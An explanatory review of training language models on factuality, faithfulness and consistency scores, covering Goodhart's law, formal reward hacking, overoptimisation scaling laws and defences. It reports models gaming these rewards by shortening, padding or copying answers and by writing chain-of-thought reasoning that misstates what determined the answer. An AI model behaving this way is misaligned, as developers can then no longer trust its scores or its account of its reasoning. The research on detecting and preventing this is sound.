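# Training language models on consistency and faithfulness scores: whether reliability improves or only the score

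## What the scores measure and how they enter training

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and answer questions well. This process produces fluency more dependably than accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

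A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the given sources. *HAD* (2025), a paper on hallucination detectors, uses nearly the same definition. Much of the literature treats these two faults separately. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "factuality" errors, which contradict the world, from unfaithfulness to a source. In its example of unfaithfulness, a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the regulator rejected it. Other authors distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality entirely. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence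 in LLMs?* (2026) gives a practical reason for doing so: checking facts requires an outside authority, but checking a statement against the evidence the model was supposed to use requires only that evidence.

Reliability, the larger goal, is how far people can depend on a model's answers to be correct, address the question, and signal doubt when the model does not know. Avoiding hallucination is only part of this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless.

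During training, developers use an auxiliary score as a proxy for reliability, which no program computes. A checker (another model or a simpler program) derives the score automatically from an output. Two such scores are common in this field. For factual precision, the checker splits an answer into separate claims and looks each one up. If evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ claims, precision is $S/T$ and the detail level is $S$. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, has precision 0.8 and detail level 8. For source support, often called faithfulness, the checker estimates the probability that the supplied passages support each sentence of the answer. The score is the share of sentences whose probability is above a threshold.

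### Four properties that come apart

An answer is true if it matches the world, and it has source support if it matches the supplied passages. Reasoning faithfulness means that the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, reflects what determined the answer. Self-consistency is agreement among a model's answers to the same question or equivalent ones.

An invented example shows that any one of these does little to guarantee the others. Four models answer a prompt that asks what year a certain bridge opened. The correct year is 1932, but the supplied passage gives 1931, and the user has added a guess of 1934.

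| Answer | Written reasoning | What determined the answer | Answers on asking again | The only property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | "The passage gives 1932." | A lucky guess | 1929, 1935, 1927 | Truth |
| 1931 | "I remember this from a history of the bridge." | The passage | 1928, 1931, 1936 | Source support |
| 1934 | "I am going by the user's guess." | The user's guess | 1930, 1937, 1931 | Reasoning faithfulness |
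| 1934 | "I worked it out from the construction dates." | The user's guess | 1934, 1934, 1934 | Self-consistency |

A checker that compares answers with the passage would accept 1931 and mark the correct year wrong. One that measures agreement would give its best score to a model that repeats the user's mistake and misreports where it came from.

Real experiments produce the same separation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. A model can reach about 75% accuracy by following the hints without solving anything robustly, so accuracy alone can't be used to tell whether it is following hints or solving problems. Reasoning faithfulness is the hardest of the four to score because nobody has a record of the model's true internal process to compare with the text. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models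 More Faithful?* (2025) uses a common workaround, which is to insert a cue that shifts the model's answer and then check whether the chain of thought accurately mentions the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which faithfulness rates were as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Consistent and faithful answers are correct often enough that the two properties are worth measuring. Supplied passages are usually right, so answers faithful to them usually are too. A model that gives three birthdays for one person is plainly guessing, and researchers already use that kind of disagreement to detect hallucinations. But these scores can become less informative once a model is trained to raise them.

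### Why developers want such scores

A program can grade a sum or a multiple-choice question by comparing the final answer with a key, but a request for a biography has no key. Human annotators could judge each answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes their feedback as high in quality but expensive and hard to extend across tasks. Labels for individual reasoning steps cost even more, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). An automatic checker, by contrast, can score every sample in a training run.

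Even when an answer key exists, training against it may reinforce the wrong behaviour. A correct final answer can follow from faulty steps, and a reward for the answer alone reinforces those steps too. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared groups of models with and without large-scale training of this kind, including some that had instead learned from another model's long reasoning. The models with this training had markedly higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks. Right-or-wrong grading also favours guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance.

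### Three ways into training

The most direct method puts the score into the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is usually the cross-entropy on reference answers, which falls as the model assigns them more probability. $L_{\text{aux}}$ falls as the auxiliary property improves, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. This works only if the auxiliary term is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in each parameter would alter it. Self-consistency often meets this condition because it can be written as a distance between probability distributions. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) runs an input through the model twice under random noise and adds to the loss the KL divergence between the two outputs, which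 measures how much one distribution differs from another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) penalises a related divergence between outputs on differently worded versions of one example, averaged over every pair of wordings.

The task term can keep a model from becoming consistent by giving every question the same answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images, so that paraphrases such as "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" would get the same probabilities. With the consistency term alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. Its answers to paraphrased questions agreed almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a weighted task term for correct answers prevented this.

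Most checkers, however, score finished text. Because text consists of discrete tokens, gradients can't pass from the score back through the text to the model. One alternative is to use the score to select training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep those that score best, and fine-tune on them as if they were reference answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences, uses the bad samples as well. Each training example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To train on an auxiliary score, developers let the checker choose: the higher-scoring answer becomes $y_w$. The loss for a pair is

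$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, by a larger factor than the rejected one's. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get more weight in the update. FLAME, one of five factuality methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt and compared, ranks its pairs by factual precision. Its developers generate the pairs before training begins and then leave them fixed, so the pairs may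 come to resemble the policy's current answers less and less.

Reinforcement learning avoids that staleness by sampling from the current policy throughout. The score enters as a reward,

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda m$$

with $m$ the auxiliary score. Li and Ng, for instance, give one point for a correct final answer and add the average over the reasoning sentences of a factuality mark: 1 if the evidence entails the sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, 0 otherwise. For open questions $r_{\text{task}}$ may be missing, and then $m$ is the whole reward. Many methods subtract a KL penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain its purpose: a learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was built from, and the penalty keeps the policy in that neighbourhood. DPO has the same restraint built in through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.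 In reinforcement learning it is optional, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out.

### GRPO, with numbers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and now underlies much of the work on these scores. For each prompt the method samples a group of answers and computes the reward of each. It then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push is the advantage,

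$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for answer $i$ in a group of $G$. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage, so an invented sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift any token's probability.

This example uses four sampled answers with $\lambda = 0.5$. A correct final answer earns $r_{\text{task}} = 1$, and $m$ is the source-support score. The rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.52, calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The last column repeats the calculation with $m$ as the only reward.

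| Answer | Correct? | $m$ | $r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5m$ | Advantage | Advantage from $m$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.76 | −0.63 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.14 | +0.63 |
| C | no | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.57 | +1.26 |
| D | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.33 | −1.26 |

When training rewards correctness, it makes the well-supported wrong answer C less likely. Once correctness is no longer rewarded, training reinforces C more than any other answer, and the correct answer A becomes less likely.

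If all four answers had been wrong, with the same values of $m$, the task reward would be equal across the group. Subtracting the mean would remove it, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel $\lambda$, so the advantages would be those in the last column whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.05. Without an auxiliary score, every answer in a group with equal rewards has zero advantage, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a common problem on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Adding $m$ restores a signal on those prompts, but the signal comes from $m$ alone, at full strength. A small $\lambda$ is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly on the hardest questions.

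### The test for a genuine gain

If training on $m$ raises $m$, that shows the optimiser has worked, but not that the answers have improved. There are theoretical reasons to expect the score and the quality of the answers to diverge as optimisation pressure grows. In one run from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), GRPO raised a model's source-support score from 87 to 99 on a set of open questions, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of expected answers that it contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

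A higher score counts as a gain in reliability only if the improvement also appears in human judgement or under a held-out checker, one that training never used. The answers must also not have become shorter, emptier or more copied, and the model must not refuse more often. The held-out checker guards against counting gains that come from the policy adapting to the training checker's mistakes. It should be a different kind of checker, since two related models may miss the same errors. For this reason, Pham and colleagues take their main judge from another model family.

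The remaining conditions are needed because a model can easily satisfy even a perfect checker. Dropping the riskiest sentences raises the share that are supported without making any of the remaining sentences more dependable. A sentence copied from the passage is almost automatically supported. An empty sentence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, passes without any evidence. Pham and colleagues therefore count the supported sentences that a model wrote itself, a number that falls when the model merely writes less. They also track copying, emptiness, refusals and length.

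Two of these conditions take some judgement to apply. A shorter answer is no worse if only padding or irrelevant material was removed, and Amatya and colleagues found that common factuality metrics credit supported claims whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. A new refusal counts against a method only if the model could answer the question before training, because abstaining on a question it would have got wrong is part of reliability.

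## Why raising a score can stop improving what it measures

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark on monetary economics by Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised a year later. Taken literally, the adage is too strong, since plenty of imperfect measures have improved the systems trained on them. It also leaves open when a measure fails and how badly. Researchers have studied both questions with proofs and experiments.

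### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Take a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

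where $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that $\pi$ earns. A step from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never do harm.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen. If the robot can act at random, this proxy can rank a worse plan higher. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

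Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. A language model is a stochastic policy, so nearly every imperfect checker is hackable in this sense. A few imperfections are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does.

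However, the theorem establishes only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest that hackable proxies may prove safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the starting model did. Under that definition, a run that loses half of its early gains in true reward does not count as hacking, though its developers would still want to know about the loss.

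### How much of a higher score is error

To see what optimisation buys on average, write an output's score as

$$m = t + e$$

with $t$ its reliability, on the same scale, and $e$ the checker's error. Suppose that $t$ and $e$ vary independently across outputs, each with a normal distribution and mean zero. To find the average $t$ of outputs with a given score, split $t$ into a multiple of $m$ and a remainder, $t = bm + u$, and choose $b$ so that $u$ is uncorrelated with $m$. This requires

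$$b = \frac{\text{cov}(t,m)}{\text{var}(m)} = \frac{\text{var}(t)}{\text{var}(t)+\text{var}(e)}$$

because $\text{cov}(t, t+e) = \text{var}(t)$ for independent $t$ and $e$. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the average of $u$ stays at zero whatever the score. Hence

$$E[t \mid m] = m\,\frac{\text{var}(t)}{\text{var}(t)+\text{var}(e)}$$

If error has the same variance as reliability, outputs that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point more reliable, and the other point comes from error. If error has three times the variance of reliability, they are only half a point more reliable.

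Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same equation and point out that it rules out a fall in reliability as the score rises. Reliability always increases by a fixed fraction of the increase in the score, so noise of this kind can only make a reported gain look larger than it is.

A real checker's errors depend on what it is checking. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore allow a covariance $c$ between $t$ and $e$, and the fraction becomes $(\text{var}(t)+c)/(\text{var}(t)+\text{var}(e)+2c)$. In the case they study, reliability varies more than error and the fraction stays positive. If error varies more, and tends to be high where reliability is low, the fraction can be negative. For example, if $\text{var}(t) = 1$, $\text{var}(e) = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a loss of a quarter of a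 point of reliability. Developers would probably notice such a checker before training, because its scores would disagree with human judgement from the start.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, as the selection threshold rises, the correlation between score and reliability among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero while their average reliability keeps growing. They call this case benign. So even if a checker can no longer rank a trained model's best answers, training on its scores may still have made the model more reliable.

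### When rare errors dominate

Under a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. An invented example shows the effect of a few large errors. Let $t$ be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the checker scores 9,999 outputs in 10,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by 10 points, whatever its quality.

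| Keep outputs that score above | Share of kept outputs that the checker overrated | Average reliability of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

At mild thresholds, the checker's errors have little effect. At strict thresholds, nearly all the kept outputs are checker failures, because these are more common than excellent outputs, so the kept outputs are no better than average. Above a threshold of 10, their average quality would rise again, because every failure in this example has the same size. Heavy-tailed errors have no maximum size, so there are always larger failures that can pass a higher threshold.

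*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if $e$ is independent of $t$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average reliability of the selected outputs falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises.

They also prove that a KL penalty does not always help. If scores are heavy-tailed on the starting model's outputs, then for any target average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy moves a small probability $w$ onto outputs that score above a high threshold $x$. This adds at least about $wx$ to the average score and gives a KL of about $w \log(w/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model gave those outputs. If $p$ shrinks as $1/x^3$, moving 1% of the probability onto outputs above 1,000 adds at least 10 points with a KL of about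 0.15. Moving 0.001% onto outputs above a million also adds at least 10 points, with a KL of about 0.0003. A companion theorem shows that if reliability is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model has almost the same average reliability.

These theorems are about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and KL, possibly with some real improvement. They also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found only small rewards, even at very large KL.

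Factual precision and source support are even safer in this respect because neither can exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But empty or copied answers can still reach the maximum score.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of reliability, loosening the KL penalty lets reliability grow without limit. Yet quality falls in experiments with real reward models, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for middling outputs and absent for the rest. Selecting for very high scores then produces middling outputs, because only those ever score above their true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors are largest where quality is lowest, and optimisation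 drives quality to its minimum.

### Leaving the range where the score works

The statistical losses described so far depend on how score and reliability vary together across a fixed set of outputs. Developers can sample those outputs before training and estimate at least the common errors. But training also changes which outputs the model produces. A checker may agree with human annotators on nearly every ordinary answer and still be badly wrong about answers that no ordinary model writes, and training makes those answers common if they score well.

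Gao and colleagues take their names for the two problems from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), which calls the loss to noise "regressional" Goodhart and failure outside the familiar range "extremal" Goodhart. They illustrate the extremal kind with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will continue to give longer answers higher scores well after extra length stops improving them.

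Pan and colleagues describe the same shift as a change from interpolation to extrapolation, because the policy moves steadily further from the data used to train the reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models still perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. It adds that accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how useful a reward model is in training.

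The two problems require different evidence. More labels on the starting model's outputs help developers measure and reduce the noise, but they provide almost no information about outputs that appear only after training, which need their own labels.

### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy using either best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They scored the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score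 first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gold score $R$, measured from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to the extremal kind of failure. Both constants differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

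For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and drawing more makes the chosen answers worse. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also fit new results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

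Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The larger of two policies did not over-optimise more than the smaller. But the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. It may share blind spots with the proxies, and these experiments cannot measure any gap between its labels and what people want.

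*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. According to the summary of that work in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

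Quality does not always rise and then fall under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection among finished outputs, in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

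Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove for a simplified model that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log C,\, K)}$$

where $C$ is the number of labelled comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on $C$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log C}$ accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score.

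If the rule is right, labels have steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log C$, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The KL budget should also grow no faster than $\log C$, because faster growth risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on best-of-$n$ and on a reweighting of fixed samples, but left policy training and human preferences to future work.

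### What the defences can do

An imperfect proxy can still be useful if training stops in time. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score rose before it fell, so training on the proxy helped up to the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past that peak, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They have to label outputs from successive checkpoints by some trusted method and stop when that measure starts to fall. Early stopping can preserve the best point of a run but can't raise it. A small labelled sample is also noisy, so the checkpoint with the best result is probably ahead partly by luck, and the final estimate should come from fresh labels.

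A KL penalty needs no labels during training, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner without improving the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk, because a targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL divergence.

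*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence for heavy-tailed scores. Rényi divergence can penalize a large increase in a rare output's probability far more heavily. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite where a fixed limit on KL does not. In its experiments, proxy and gold scores also agreed more closely under Rényi divergence than under KL.

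Combining several scores reduces noise, as Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest. If four checkers have independent errors, each with the same variance as reliability, averaging their scores divides the error variance by four. A 2-point gain in the average score then brings a 1.6-point gain in reliability, compared with 1 point for a single checker. Shared mistakes limit the benefit. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four checkers bring only 1.23 points, and no number of them can bring more than 1.33. Repeated answers from one model are as likely to share mistakes as related checkers are. Using the lowest score instead of the average is stricter, because an output can then get an undeserved high score only if every checker overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

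A refreshed checker deals most directly with unfamiliar outputs. Developers collect answers from the current policy, obtain new labels for them, retrain the checker and carry on. The labels must come from people or some other independent source, since the old checker's verdicts would only pass on its mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculate what refreshing could be worth if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds gives

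$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so refreshing adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score and leaves the loss to noise untouched. Two rounds instead of one add about $0.69\,\beta d$, and it takes a further two rounds to add that much again. They did not test this prediction, and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

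## Rewarding the share of correct claims in long answers

To reduce false statements in biographies and other long answers, developers usually train models on factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. But a model can raise this share by saying less or by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Models have done both in experiments, and the more careful experiments show which changes to the reward help.

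### From an answer to a number

The usual pipeline goes back to FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which splits a biography into short statements with one piece of information each and checks them against Wikipedia. This works less well outside biographies, because other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and illustrations, and FActScore treats all of these as claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, also found that it leaves pronouns unresolved. One claim it extracted was "His notable film credits include The Game", with no indication of whose credits these were. Several groups have since used VeriScore, the checker Song, Kim and Iyyer built, for training as well as evaluation.

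VeriScore first uses a language model to extract the verifiable claims from each sentence of an answer, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with enough detail for a reader to identify it. The model skips advice, fiction and opinion. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A second model labels the claim supported only if these results back every part of it.

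The last step turns the labels into a score. If the evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and $F_1@K$ is zero when no claim has support. Measuring true recall would take a list of every relevant fact, which nobody has. $K$ replaces that list with a number of supported claims that counts as enough. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. They took $F_1@K$ from an earlier checker called SAFE. It is high only if precision and recall are both high.

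VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so the label does not mean that the claim is false. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3% and left the other 42% undecided. A "hallucination rate" from such a checker may therefore consist largely of claims that a few search snippets could not settle. For example, the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era failed because no search result mentioned the animals and the era together. The claims that passed read like sentences from an encyclopedia. Such failures add noise to an evaluation and can bias training, because the reward favours claims that are easy to look up over claims that take several documents to establish.

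These checkers were too slow to score every sample during training, so early work scored answers in advance. Tian and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to build preference pairs and trained on them with DPO, as FLAME later did. Precision often rose, but the answers became less detailed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, suggest a likely cause. Answers without false statements tend to be shorter, so the preferred answer in a pair is usually the shorter one, and DPO teaches the model to write shorter answers. In their own work, they used only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most about 10%.

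### Brevity and padding

Their main method, first released in 2025, uses GRPO and scores answers as the model produces them. By running VeriScore's steps in parallel, they cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The reward for an answer $y$ has three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third discourages irrelevant answers by adding $\mu$ only if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

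An invented example shows why the first two terms are not enough. A user asks about a lawyer's career. Answer A makes 20 relevant claims, of which 14 are correct. Answer B makes three safe claims, all correct. Answer C repeats A and adds 20 true claims about the law in general. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and leaves out the relevance term.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | $F_1@K$ with $K = 20$ | Reward |
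|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant, some errors | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| B: three safe claims | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| C: A plus padding | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

For A, the reward is $14/21 + 0.1 \log 15$, or 0.67 plus 0.27. Precision alone would rank the three safe claims first, although they give the user the least information. The detail term lifts A slightly above B. But C gets the highest reward and the highest $F_1@K$, despite containing the same six errors as A, because neither formula takes the question into account.

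Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw something very like C in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about that subject.

A relevance bonus prevents this only if it outweighs the gain from padding. Suppose the judge prefers A to the reference answer but does not prefer a padded version. With $\mu = 0.1$, the value Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, and no detail term, adding nine off-topic claims to A raises its precision term by exactly 0.1, which cancels the lost bonus. With a tenth claim, the padded answer scores higher than A. If the reward also includes the detail term with $\lambda = 0.1$, six off-topic claims are enough for the padded answer to score higher. Padding will therefore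 probably return as $\lambda$ grows.

### What win rates exposed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then ran GRPO on another 4,000 questions with different versions of the reward. They averaged the evaluation results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each new answer with the original model's answer, so a win rate of 50% means that quality has not changed overall.

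| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
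| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, possibly in part because of the added 1 in the denominator. With it, a single correct claim earns only 0.5 while ten correct claims earn 0.91, so even the precision term slightly rewards length. The model instead gamed the reward by writing less relevant answers, and the win rate fell to 43.5%.

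Adding a small reward for detail then improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate under the judge fell to 36.9%. On inspection, the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Choosing among these models by precision and detail would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest win rate.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With the larger weight on detail, the win rate fell back below 50%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report the model with $\lambda = 0$ as their main result, so the 23.1-point gain in precision came without any explicit reward for detail. The number of supported claims still rose by 23%, and the number of unsupported claims fell by half.

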